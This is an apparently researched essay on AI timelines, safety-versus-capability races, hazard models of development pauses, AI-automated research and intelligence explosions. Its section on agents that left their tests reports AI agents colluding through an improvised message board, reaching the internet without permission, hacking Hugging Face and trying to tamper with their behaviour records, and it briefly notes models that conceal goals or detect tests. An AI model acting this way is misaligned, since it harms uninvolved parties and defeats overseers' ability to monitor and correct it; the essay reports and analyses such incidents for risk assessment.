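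In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* (2026), the philosopher Richard Chappell argues that superintelligence is only a matter of time, that a reasonable person should give it at least a 1% chance of arriving within five years, and that we can't be confident humanity would survive it for long. In his view, even a 1% chance of such a technology within a decade justifies urgent research and precautions. He adds that slow progress would not remove the danger, because people could lose power gradually.

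Chappell leaves open which precautions to take. A 1% chance easily justifies paying for research and testing, but it is a much weaker reason to halt development, which could delay medical and economic benefits for everyone. His argument also holds only if work done now would reduce the danger, which some of his critics deny.

### Will the safeguards be ready in time?

If caution makes sense even when AGI is decades away, a nearer date matters mainly because it makes the safeguards more likely to be late. A simple model shows by how much. Suppose the safeguards need R more years of work, and that AGI, as long as it hasn't arrived, has the same chance of arriving each year. If its median arrival is M years away, the chance that it still hasn't arrived is one half after M years, a quarter after 2M years, and 2^(-R/M) after R years. The chance that AI comes before the safeguards is therefore

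P(AI first) = 1 − 2^(−R/M)

Suppose the safeguards take ten years to develop. If the median date for AGI is 25 years away, there is a 24% chance that AGI will arrive before they are ready. If the median is six years away, the chance is 69%. The nearer date nearly triples the chance of being unprepared, even though the AI itself is no more dangerous.

The ten-year figure is invented, and R matters as much as M. Someone who thinks existing alignment methods need only two more years of work gets 5% for the distant date and 21% for the near one. Someone who thinks the work will take fifty years gets 75% and more than 99%. Two people can therefore agree on when AGI will arrive and still disagree about whether to worry. The model also leaves out several complications. Real forecasts usually peak within a few years and then tail off slowly, safeguards are never simply finished, and unprepared people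 might still be lucky.

A more serious problem is that R may depend on M. Researchers can't do all their safety work in advance, because they need capable models to study. For example, they can't learn much about how a model conceals its goals until they have a model able to conceal them. Better models can also do some of the research themselves. The progress that brings AGI closer would therefore also shorten the remaining safety work. The formula depends only on the ratio of R to M. If faster progress cuts the median from 25 years to six and the remaining safety work from ten years to 2.4, the chance that AI comes first stays at 24%. If the safety work shrinks only to five years, the chance rises to 44%. A nearer date therefore makes people less prepared unless safety work speeds up as much as AI progress does.

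AI models probably won't speed up alignment research that much. AI companies use the same models to develop capabilities, and much alignment research is hard to check, which is the kind of work where models have improved more slowly. For example, the most direct way to learn whether an AI behaves well because it is aligned or because it is waiting for a chance to seize power is to give it that chance, which nobody can safely do.

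For safety research that needs advanced models, the time between the first models worth studying and the first dangerous ones matters more than the date of AGI. That time may be shorter if AGI comes soon. Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor argue in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) that early dates tend to go with fast takeoffs. AI can improve its own software faster than it can expand chip production, and companies will probably automate the software work first. If each improvement is hard to make, AGI arrives later and takeoff is slower. MacAskill and Taylor also give one reason an early date might be safer. AGI that arrives soon will probably come from language models, which learn a lot about human values from human text, and later methods might lack this advantage. They still think an AI takeover is more likely if AGI comes early.

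### Small chances of vast harm

If the stakes are high enough, a tiny probability seems to justify almost any sacrifice. In the extreme case, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with an enormous reward. If you care only about the average outcome, a big enough promise outweighs any doubt about the stranger's honesty. Most people would refuse, and some of them think the argument for AI safety deserves the same response.

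But the probabilities in Chappell's argument aren't minuscule. Suppose superintelligence has a 1% chance of arriving this decade and would then have a 10% chance of killing everyone. That is a one in a thousand chance of extinction over ten years, or an average of eight million deaths among people alive today. The annual chance is about one in ten thousand. As an ordinary precaution, the Netherlands long designed the sea defences of its most populous region to withstand a storm with that annual probability. Arguments that also count trillions of future people are more vulnerable to the mugging objection, because they can make much smaller probabilities look decisive.

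Sceptics can instead deny that the chance is as high as 1%. In the comments on Chappell's essay, one critic argued that superintelligence could arrive in any of a great many decades, so the chance for any particular one is far below 1%. He thought recent progress should not raise that estimate, because language models can't assess what they are unable to do and efficiently learn it. Chappell replied that superintelligence is much more likely to arrive in a decade when progress has surprised almost everyone and many experts take the possibility seriously than in a decade picked at random. Another commenter, being deliberately cautious, spread a 25% chance evenly over the next century to get 2.5% per decade, then divided by five for the coming decade. He thought the resulting 0.5% chance was still worth worrying about.

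A third commenter objected to relying on what experts believe. He wrote that far more professors believe in Hinduism than in near-term AGI, and asked whether we should therefore also give Hinduism more than a 1% chance of being correct. The number of believers does prove little, but AGI would break no known law of nature, and some of the world's largest companies are spending enormous sums to build it. Even forecasters who expect AGI relatively late now give it far more than 1%. Ord, for example, thinks AI has about a one in five chance of transforming the world within five years.

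### Failed forecasts and false alarms

People have often predicted thinking machines too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Chappell's critic went back further, to Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, in which she warned against exaggerated ideas of the machine's powers. The early progress had been exciting, but engineers did not complete ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, until 1945. Chappell answered that Lovelace could have been 99% sure that progress would soon stall and still have thought her decade more promising than most.

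Lovelace also warned of the opposite mistake, writing that people who discover they have overrated something new tend to undervalue it afterwards. Confident denials have also proved wrong. As the NZ Herald recounts, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine" in 1933. The next day Leo Szilard worked out how a chain reaction could do it, and twelve years later atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Russell is fond of this example, but it favors his argument unusually well, since people rarely remember the physicists who correctly dismissed ideas that came to nothing. The record as a whole is a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure when human-level AI will arrive, including people who are sure that it is far away.

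False alarms do harm even if the argument for caution is sound, because people stop listening, and they are unavoidable. In the illustration with a median of six years, AGI has an 11% chance of arriving in any given year. Someone who warns every January that it might arrive that year will, on average, give about eight warnings that seem false before the one that comes true. The public may have stopped paying attention by then, even if the probabilities were exactly right.

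Ord argues that when forecasters name a single year, most people treat it as the date after which they can complain that nothing has happened. He expects some of these complaints at the end of 2027, because so many news outlets reported *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. If AGI then arrives in 2035, the people best prepared to deal with it may already have lost their influence. Some campaigners for a pause in AI development conclude that everyone should talk less about dates and choose policies that make sense whenever AGI arrives. Others reply that forecasts have persuaded officials to take AI seriously when they would otherwise have focused on another problem.

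Forecasters can limit the damage by giving probabilities. One of Chappell's critics complained that nobody can ever show such forecasts to be false, which is true of a single forecast. If someone gives AGI a 2% chance of arriving this decade and it doesn't arrive, they can still claim to have been right. But if they make hundreds of forecasts, including some about nearer and smaller events, others can check their record.

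### Can people prepare for a technology that doesn't exist?

Ng implied that work on a remote problem is wasted when he compared killer robots to overpopulation on Mars. Chappell's critic argued this in more detail. He thinks researchers can't study the safety of AGI because it doesn't exist, and that most of what they call AI safety research has no measurable effect on the risk. He also thinks governments could only ban AI research altogether, because they don't know what kind of technology they would have to regulate, and that companies, universities and governments already give the subject plenty of attention.

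The history of AI gives him some support. In 2016, nobody had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. People trying to make the leading AI systems safe then were working on machines quite unlike those of 2026, and much of their work was of little use later.

This objection gets weaker as AGI gets closer. If AGI arrives in three years, companies will probably build it with methods close to the ones they use now, and researchers can already experiment on similar systems. If it arrives in thirty, today's technical work may well not apply to it. People could still use those decades to train researchers and build expertise in government, which would help with almost any kind of AI. Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, when Dafoe was trying to found a field he called AI governance and Ord had no idea what he meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners,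 and nobody could have created it in the last year before AGI.

The critic's point about attention matters more to a donor deciding where to give the next million dollars than to a government deciding whether to fund work on the risk. A problem can already get so much attention that the donor's money would do more good elsewhere, and still deserve public funding.

### Which dates should people plan for?

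People who already work on AI safety have to decide which possible arrival dates to plan for. That choice depends on more than how likely each date is. MacAskill and Taylor separate a date's probability from its leverage, which is how much good a given effort does if that date turns out to be right. Someone who thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027 should still plan for 2027 if their work would do more than twice as much good in that case.

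Many people in the field think safety work has the most effect if AGI comes early. In that case the danger is greater and fewer people will have worked on it, so each person's contribution counts for more. It is also easier to plan for 2027 than for 2045, because the companies, officials and technical methods that matter will mostly be the ones that matter now. And work for an early date often remains useful if AGI comes late, while a ten-year project won't be finished in time if AGI comes in three.

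Extra safety work doesn't always reduce the risk more when the danger is greater, though. In the illustration where the safeguards need ten years, suppose extra effort finishes them one year sooner. The chance that AI comes first then falls by about four percentage points if the median date is six years away, and by about two if it is 25 years away. If the median is two years away, the chance falls by only about one point, because the safeguards will almost certainly be late anyway.

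MacAskill and Taylor add that people would have more money, researchers and knowledge if AGI came later. They estimate that the effective altruism community, which supports a lot of AI safety work, has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, it would be two to six times larger in 2035 than in 2027. A later date also gives people more time to spend money well, which is hard to do quickly.

Their most original point is that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. They each estimated how well it would go for three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research, multiplying the chances of avoiding four failures: a group of fewer than twenty people taking control of nearly everything, some other global catastrophe, power ending up with people whose values are too poor, and a breakdown in how people reflect on their values or compromise over them. A score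 of 1 would mean a nearly ideal future was certain if AI didn't take over.

| AI research fully automated by the end of | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Taylor and MacAskill both give the highest score to 2035. To do as much good in the 2027 case as in the 2035 case, someone would have to reduce the risk of takeover by 29% more on Taylor's figures and 54% more on MacAskill's. They think experienced researchers and policy experts who can start immediately probably meet that standard and should concentrate on early dates. They advise funders to focus on dates closer to 2035. They tentatively recommend even later dates, such as 2045, to people who want to improve the future in other ways, like preventing coups.

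The scores are weak evidence. MacAskill's figure for 2027 is about a fifth of Taylor's, and the four probabilities Taylor gives for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14. Forethought calls the work a rough research note, and MacAskill and Taylor admit that on another day they might have ranked 2027 highest. The low scores for 2045 depend heavily on their view that China is more likely to lead by then, and that Chinese leadership would make an extreme concentration of power more likely. Their point that leverage depends on more than the size of the risk doesn't rely on these numbers. But that point is no reason for governments to worry less about a near date, because MacAskill and Taylor are advising a small group of people on where to work, and they agree that an early AGI would be more dangerous.

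People who agree about the probabilities can still sensibly plan for different dates. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, suggests that employees of leading AI companies and officials in key government posts should concentrate on very early dates, and high-school students on later ones. An official may have left office by 2035, and a student will have little influence in 2027.

Ord thinks most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed people disagree so much about when AI will transform the world that he thinks nobody should be confident of a narrow range of years. His own 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred. Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 was also broad, despite his reputation. It implied a 28% chance that AI would match top experts during the current US presidential term, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after that, and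 24% for later. Planning only for the next term, the most likely one, would ignore nearly two-thirds of the probability.

Ord expects ministers to make two mistakes with this uncertainty. One is to pick whichever credible date suits them. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as normal, because experts also consider it credible that it won't erupt. The other is to wait until the date becomes clear, when AGI may be almost here and only crude emergency measures may be left. He wants governments to prepare more for an early date than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least ready then.

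He suspects that AI safety specialists have the opposite problem and neglect slow projects. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an influence. If AI has a one in five chance of transforming the world in that time, the book loses about a fifth of its expected value. If the chance is one in two, it loses half, so the argument for slow projects is weaker for people with shorter timelines. The METR report in November moved several forecasts earlier, so more people are now in that position. But even if the chance is one in two, a slow project that would do three times as much good as a quick one is the better choice.

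### The evidence dilemma

Whether to wait for the date to become clear is part of a wider problem for governments, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the "evidence dilemma". AI's abilities change quickly, but researchers need time to gather and assess evidence about its risks. Policymakers who act too early may entrench rules that are ineffective or harmful, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, AI may cause harm first. More than a hundred experts contributed to the report, and more than thirty countries and international organisations helped to guide it. The report doesn't recommend any particular policy.

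The evidence comes slowly partly because the science is immature. Researchers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, and can't guarantee that it will avoid a particular behaviour. Tests before release can also mislead them. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which language models trained to sound warm became 10–30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well as the originals on standard benchmarks. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a good test result is less reassuring than it used to be.

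The report is already out of date. It covers evidence published before December 2025 and says that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Three months after publication, the best model could do three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. The report also concluded that existing systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control. The attack on Hugging Face in July was much more serious than most readers would have expected from the 2025 evidence, though it did not meet the report's definition of loss of control, which requires that people have no clear way to regain it.

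A nearer date makes waiting riskier. Suppose a government studies the problem for five years before doing anything. In the simple model, AGI has a 13% chance of arriving during the study if the median date is 25 years away, and a 44% chance if it is six years away.

A nearer date doesn't justify every early measure, because a bad rule would still do harm and officials would have less time to correct it. The most defensible measures, such as independent testing and compulsory reports of serious incidents, produce evidence and are easy to reverse. Some of the missing evidence, like the material Anthropic redacted from METR's November report, already exists inside the companies, which know how they trained their models and how the models performed in internal tests. Governments could get it sooner by requiring more disclosure, without having to settle when AGI will arrive.

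Another way to avoid relying on a predicted date is to tie precautions to what AI can do. Several companies have made "if-then" commitments, promising specific safeguards if a model shows a specific dangerous ability. If AGI comes late, the strictest safeguards aren't needed for a while, and nobody has to defend a failed forecast. But these commitments work only if testers notice the ability in time and the safeguard is ready when they do, and both are less likely if AGI comes early.

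## How could faster development make a catastrophe more likely?

Two companies could build AGI in the same year but run very different risks on the way. Suppose one improves its models in small steps over five years, while the other starts late and makes the same progress in six months. The second company has far less time to study each model, test it and fix what goes wrong. Speed is most worrying during takeoff, when the pace of progress could rise sharply.

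### What speed leaves less time for

If capabilities advance twice as fast but safety research doesn't speed up, each new model arrives after half as many months of safety research.

Safety research can speed up too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes an experiment on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers, and how much of that gap each method closed. Two people closed about 23% of it in a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97%, with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

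Testing is easier to cut than research, because a company can just release the model sooner. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers less than a week to check its o3 model for dangers, whereas testers of GPT-4 had six months. One GPT-4 tester said that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. The report, which relied on unnamed sources, is decent evidence about OpenAI in early 2025 but weak evidence about the industry in late 2026.

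Speed also strains the checks companies make while they build a model. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and the company found that human review had become a bottleneck. It now has Claude read every proposed change first. Anthropic found that this automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. That is useful, but Claude also wrote most of the code, and a reviewer with the same blind spots as the author will miss the same mistakes. The company warns that small flaws in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more common and harder to understand.

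Faster development could also mean bigger differences between one model and the next. Tom Davidson, who studies takeoff speeds, described an extreme case in a talk at Anthropic in 2023. If AI could do all of a laboratory's research and made software progress ten times faster, training methods could become 10,000 times more efficient in one year. He compared this to going from GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, to almost GPT-4, except that the starting point would already match the best human researchers. This jump might happen just as dangerous abilities were emerging and existing alignment methods were starting to fail.

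When models improve in small steps, testers have a chance to notice a dangerous ability while it is still weak and to check whether a safety method keeps working. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) warned that methods that work on present systems but fail on stronger ones could create a false sense of security. After a large jump, a company may not discover such a failure until it has built the model it most needs to control.

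Laws and public institutions change more slowly than technology does. If AI progress sped up tenfold, a law that took two years to pass and put into force would take effect after twenty years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, considers a scenario in which decades of scientific and technological development are compressed into years or months. Decisions about new weapons, medicines and kinds of power that would otherwise be spread over decades would have to be made in that time.

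Some defences could keep up with faster attacks. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI could speed up both attackers and defenders in computer security. The contest is less even in biology, where AI could help design both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself while people have to manufacture the vaccine, distribute it and inject it into one person at a time. A fast enough advance could also upset the balance between states, because rivals who saw one country's modest lead becoming decisive might attack first.

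### A model of the hazard

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has turned part of this argument into mathematics. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the takeoff period and treats catastrophe as a hazard, the chance per month that people irreversibly lose control of AI, given that they haven't lost it yet:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed) × e^(−S)

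State hazard is the danger per month from using a model of a given capability. Step hazard is the danger, per unit of capability gained, from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Speed is the capability gained per month. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which Gan measures by the protection it gives, so that each increase of 0.69 in S halves the hazard.

Hazards add up over time. If the cumulative hazard is H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. A probability of 75% corresponds to an H of 1.39.

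If a company doubles its speed and we leave safety knowledge out of the formula, step hazard per month doubles, but the company takes half as many months to reach the same capability, so total step hazard is unchanged. Total state hazard falls because the company spends less time with each model. Speed by itself therefore makes the takeoff safer, and the case for slowing down depends entirely on what people learn in the extra time.

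Learning can easily reverse the result. In Gan's scenario, the takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed, and safety research adds 0.086 to S each month. By the end, this cuts the last model's hazard to 21% of what it would otherwise have been. If the company made the same progress in nine months while safety research kept its monthly pace, the figure would be 46%. The last steps would then be more than twice as dangerous. Operating the last model would also be more than twice as dangerous per month, but the company would do so for half as long, so the two effects on state hazard would nearly cancel out.

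Gan counts testing as part of safety research, so the formula covers lost testing as well as lost knowledge. It leaves out the danger of larger jumps, because it assigns one leap the same step hazard as ten small steps over the same distance. If danger rises more than proportionally with speed, the formula understates the case for slowing down. It also leaves out delays in laws and institutions, except where they affect loss of control, because Gan does not model misuse or concentration of power.

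### When does a pause help?

Suppose a company stops improving its models for d months, continues its safety research, and then resumes exactly the path it would have followed. Let m be the safety knowledge it gains each month, w the monthly hazard of the models in use when the pause begins, and H the cumulative hazard that lay ahead.

During the pause there are no steps, so the only danger comes from existing models. It starts at w and shrinks as knowledge grows, reaching w × e^(−mu) after u months. Added up over the whole pause, this comes to

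extra exposure = (w/m) × (1 − e^(−md))

When the company resumes, it has md more safety knowledge, which multiplies every later hazard by e^(−md). That removes H × (1 − e^(−md)) from the danger ahead. Subtracting the extra exposure gives the net effect:

reduction in cumulative hazard = (1 − e^(−md)) × (H − w/m)

The first bracket is always positive, so the pause helps only if H is greater than w/m, or mH is greater than w. This means that a month of research must remove more danger from the future than there is in waiting for that month.

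Take m = 0.086, w = 0.01, H = 1.39 and a pause of 12 months. The first bracket is 0.64 and the second is 1.27, so the pause removes 0.82 and leaves 0.57. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 43%. The result depends heavily on how fast people learn, as the same calculation shows with other inputs:

| Safety knowledge gained per month (m) | Monthly hazard at the start of the pause (w) | Chance of catastrophe after a 12-month pause |
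|---|---|---|
| 0.086 | 0.00235 | 40% |
| 0.086 | 0.01 | 43% |
| 0.043 | 0.01 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 74% |
| 0 | 0.01 | 78% |

With no learning, the formula reduces to an extra exposure of w × d. The pause then only keeps today's models in use for another year before the same dangers arrive, which raises the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 78%. But with these figures, a month of research only has to remove more than about 0.7% of the later hazard for a pause to help.

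Nobody has measured any of these inputs. The 75% is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, which also judged that a system of independent risk assessments and legal limits could cut it to about 40%. Gan treated that system as a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff and worked backwards to the learning rate that would produce the 40%. The scenario therefore assumes the large fall in the first row, and it would be circular to cite that fall as evidence that a year's pause would work. Gan calls the magnitudes "judgments, not estimates". Someone who starts from a 10% chance of catastrophe, and scales down the danger of waiting to match, gets about 4% after the same pause.

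In the model, whether a pause helps depends partly on when it happens. In Gan's 18-month scenario, three quarters of the danger falls in roughly the last three months, when capability rises fastest. By then the AI models already in use are dangerous, and little of the takeoff remains for new knowledge to make safer. From about month 16, a pause would make things worse if researchers learned at the usual rate during it. People may not be alarmed enough to pause until it is too late for a pause to help. But an early pause has a weakness too, because what researchers learn from weak models may not apply to strong ones.

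In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that researchers can learn more from extra time now than they could in 2023. A pause made little sense then, he writes, because they would have had nothing useful to do with it. The models of that year could hardly act as agents or deceive anyone, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models give researchers plenty to study, and that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He may well be right, but no one can yet say how much a month of that research reduces the risk.

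### How much of AI research does AI do?

If AI is speeding up its own development, safety researchers will have to speed up too. But almost any technology contributes to its own improvement. Engineers use computers to design better chips, for example, and nobody expects this to cause runaway progress. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Tom Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish ordinary feedback loops from self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI could keep accelerating its own progress even if people supplied no more researchers or computing power.

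The companies' figures show that the feedback loop has become much stronger. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its systems in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In one standard test, the company asks a model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic warns against treating these results as speedups in real training, because they depend on how inefficient the original code was.

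Choosing what to do next is harder to automate. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestion better in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and in 64% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had deliberately picked the researchers' mistakes, so these results don't show that Claude makes better choices overall. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time.

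Anthropic reports that by August 2026, AI was completing 26% of the company's AI research and development with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. OpenAI and Google report that their staff use AI in nearly all technical work, a much weaker claim. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark saw a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

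None of these figures measures the speed of AI progress. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would go only about 35% faster. Even if AI did 80% of it instantly, the remaining 20% would limit the speedup to a factor of five, a constraint known as Amdahl's law. The true gain could be larger than 35% because AI also helps with the work that people still lead, but more code doesn't necessarily make research faster. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on Anthropic's research teams, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could have without AI. The company thinks the real figure was somewhat lower.

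Outsiders have been more sceptical. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, saw "some marketing" in Anthropic's account along with a lot of sincere belief, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI's newest public model, GPT-6 Astra, still fails some research debugging problems that the company's experienced staff can solve in hours or days.

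The pace of progress has risen, though the evidence does not yet establish that it has doubled for a sustained period. The doubling time of METR's time horizon has fallen from about seven months to about four, which makes the rate about 1.75 times as high. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer. METR's November assessment of Anthropic gives his claim some support, but it was an estimate for one company in one month. Several more estimates at that level, from more than one company, would be much more convincing.

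### Could progress run away?

The best-known warning that faster development could make a catastrophe more likely came from Chan and colleagues in September 2026. Chan's co-authors include Hinton, Bengio, Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. They think AI is on course to do most AI research, and possibly all of it, within a few years. The agreement between rival companies and their critics is notable, but much of the evidence on automation comes from figures the companies published about themselves.

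The argument focuses on software, which AI can improve without waiting for new chips. Once AI matched expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading company's computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands the leading companies now employ. Those AI researchers would then improve the software they run on, making the workforce larger and more capable.

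Ideas get harder to find, however, and the loop runs away only if they don't get harder too quickly. Davidson illustrates this with a hypothetical AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Three papers' worth of ideas are enough to run twice as many copies on the same chips, so after three months there are two researchers. If the next doubling takes four papers, they finish it in two months, and progress accelerates. If it takes eight, they need four months, and progress slows down. Progress accelerates only when each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last.

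Economists express this as a number called the returns to research effort, r. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. When Davidson gave his talk in 2023, data on image recognition suggested that r for AI was very close to 1. Chan and colleagues rely on later estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If AI did all the research, r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise to ten times today's within about a year and a half.

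Several bottlenecks could slow or prevent a software-driven explosion in AI progress. A million AI researchers would compete for the same chips to run their experiments. The limited data suggest that such an explosion would be impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models. Nobody knows whether they do, since researchers can already learn a good deal about large models from small ones. Some research tasks may also be hard to automate, and AI may have to wait for data from slow physical experiments when a computer cannot check the answers.

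Time is the hardest constraint to avoid. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and a company cannot use the new model to build the next one until it is ready. This "generation time", the time it takes to go once round the loop, is central to Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He argues that growth towards infinity at a fixed date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, although growth could still be faster than exponential. Companies could shorten the loop by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by training for less time and accepting a smaller gain. In Davidson's example, a company whose software had become 10,000 times more efficient could train for one month instead of three and keep a gain of more than 3,000 times.

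Chan and colleagues conclude that the productivity gains from AI research have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. The second claim is less certain, because it depends on extrapolating from companies' internal data, and the values of r date from when people did the research. They also acknowledge that AI might become superhuman in narrow fields long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond.

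Whether growth would continue forever makes little difference to safety. A tenfold acceleration that ended after a year because ideas ran out would still fit ten years of software progress into that year. Whether safeguards kept up would depend on how much the acceleration also sped up safety research, and on whether people could still follow what the AI was doing. Chan and colleagues report that recent generations of models have become harder to oversee, and that the problem of reliably using AI to oversee AI is still unsolved.

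### Agents that left their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of roughly 1,200 AI agents, which it had meant to keep isolated from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through an improvised message board, gained access to the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face to get private information, and tried to tamper with the records of their behaviour. Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for a large part of the industry, and had nothing to do with the task OpenAI had set. OpenAI says the attack took place on 11–13 July, and that it worked out on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in on 16 July.

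Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but the agents' behavior disturbed Amodei. He described them as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and argued that a more capable swarm, even if no worse aligned, could have caused a catastrophe.

Other organisations had similar but milder incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests, the earliest in April. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, published a report on agents taking unauthorised actions during cyber testing.

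Ordinary error explains much of this. Anthropic had configured its tests wrongly, and OpenAI's isolation did not work. Engineers made mistakes like these long before anyone was racing to build AGI, and the public evidence does not show whether OpenAI would have caught its mistake with more time. The British incident is also evidence that haste is not the whole explanation, since the institute has no product to sell, although the companies' release dates may well affect its timetable.

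But the same mistake is far more serious with a stronger model. In 2023, a badly isolated test would probably have done little harm, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently for long or carry out a serious cyberattack. Three years later, a similar lapse let agents break into another company. Alignment failed as well as isolation, because the agents had to misuse the opening. OpenAI's precautions had not improved as quickly as its agents. People who worry about the speed of development predict this kind of lag, and it could have happened even if nobody at OpenAI cut corners.

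Faster development also gives companies less time to learn from an incident before a worse one becomes possible. Amodei worries that within 6–12 months a swarm like the one in July could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a personal fear, and the figure is not based on a calculation. If he is right, companies that developed at a third of the pace would have 18–36 months to apply the lessons of July. They would also run agents roughly like today's for longer, and so might have more incidents, but people could still clean up after most of them.

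Investigators would need to know how long each company spent checking its tests, what it knew about its agents beforehand, and how often similar tests ended without trouble to distinguish haste from ordinary error. Companies hold most of that information. Chan and colleagues found that existing reporting laws either do not adequately cover companies' use of AI in their own research or do not specify what companies must measure.

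## Why do developers who see the danger keep racing?

Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk have all warned that AI could be catastrophic. In September 2026 all four backed the idea of slowing its development, but their companies kept building stronger models. The usual explanation is that if one company slows down alone, it loses its lead while its rivals carry on, and most of the danger remains. Racing here means developing AI faster than a company would if it could hold its rivals to the same pace.

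Economists and AI researchers have built several mathematical models of this situation. The models can't prove that companies behave this way, but they show what strengthens the incentive to race and when companies might restrain one another without a government forcing them to.

### Cutting safety to win

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, which appeared in a journal in 2016. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster, so a safety level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster.

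A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to the other teams, where e stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team with an e of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an e of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the best team leads the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. That gives the runner-up an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). The leader stays ahead only if overtaking isn't worthwhile, so the most safety it can afford is given by

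s − Δ = s(1 − e), and therefore s = Δ/e

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity were half as strong, the leader could choose 0.6, and the chance would fall to 40%.

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from a range between 0 and some maximum. A high maximum means that skill decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety. For a maximum of 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

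| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

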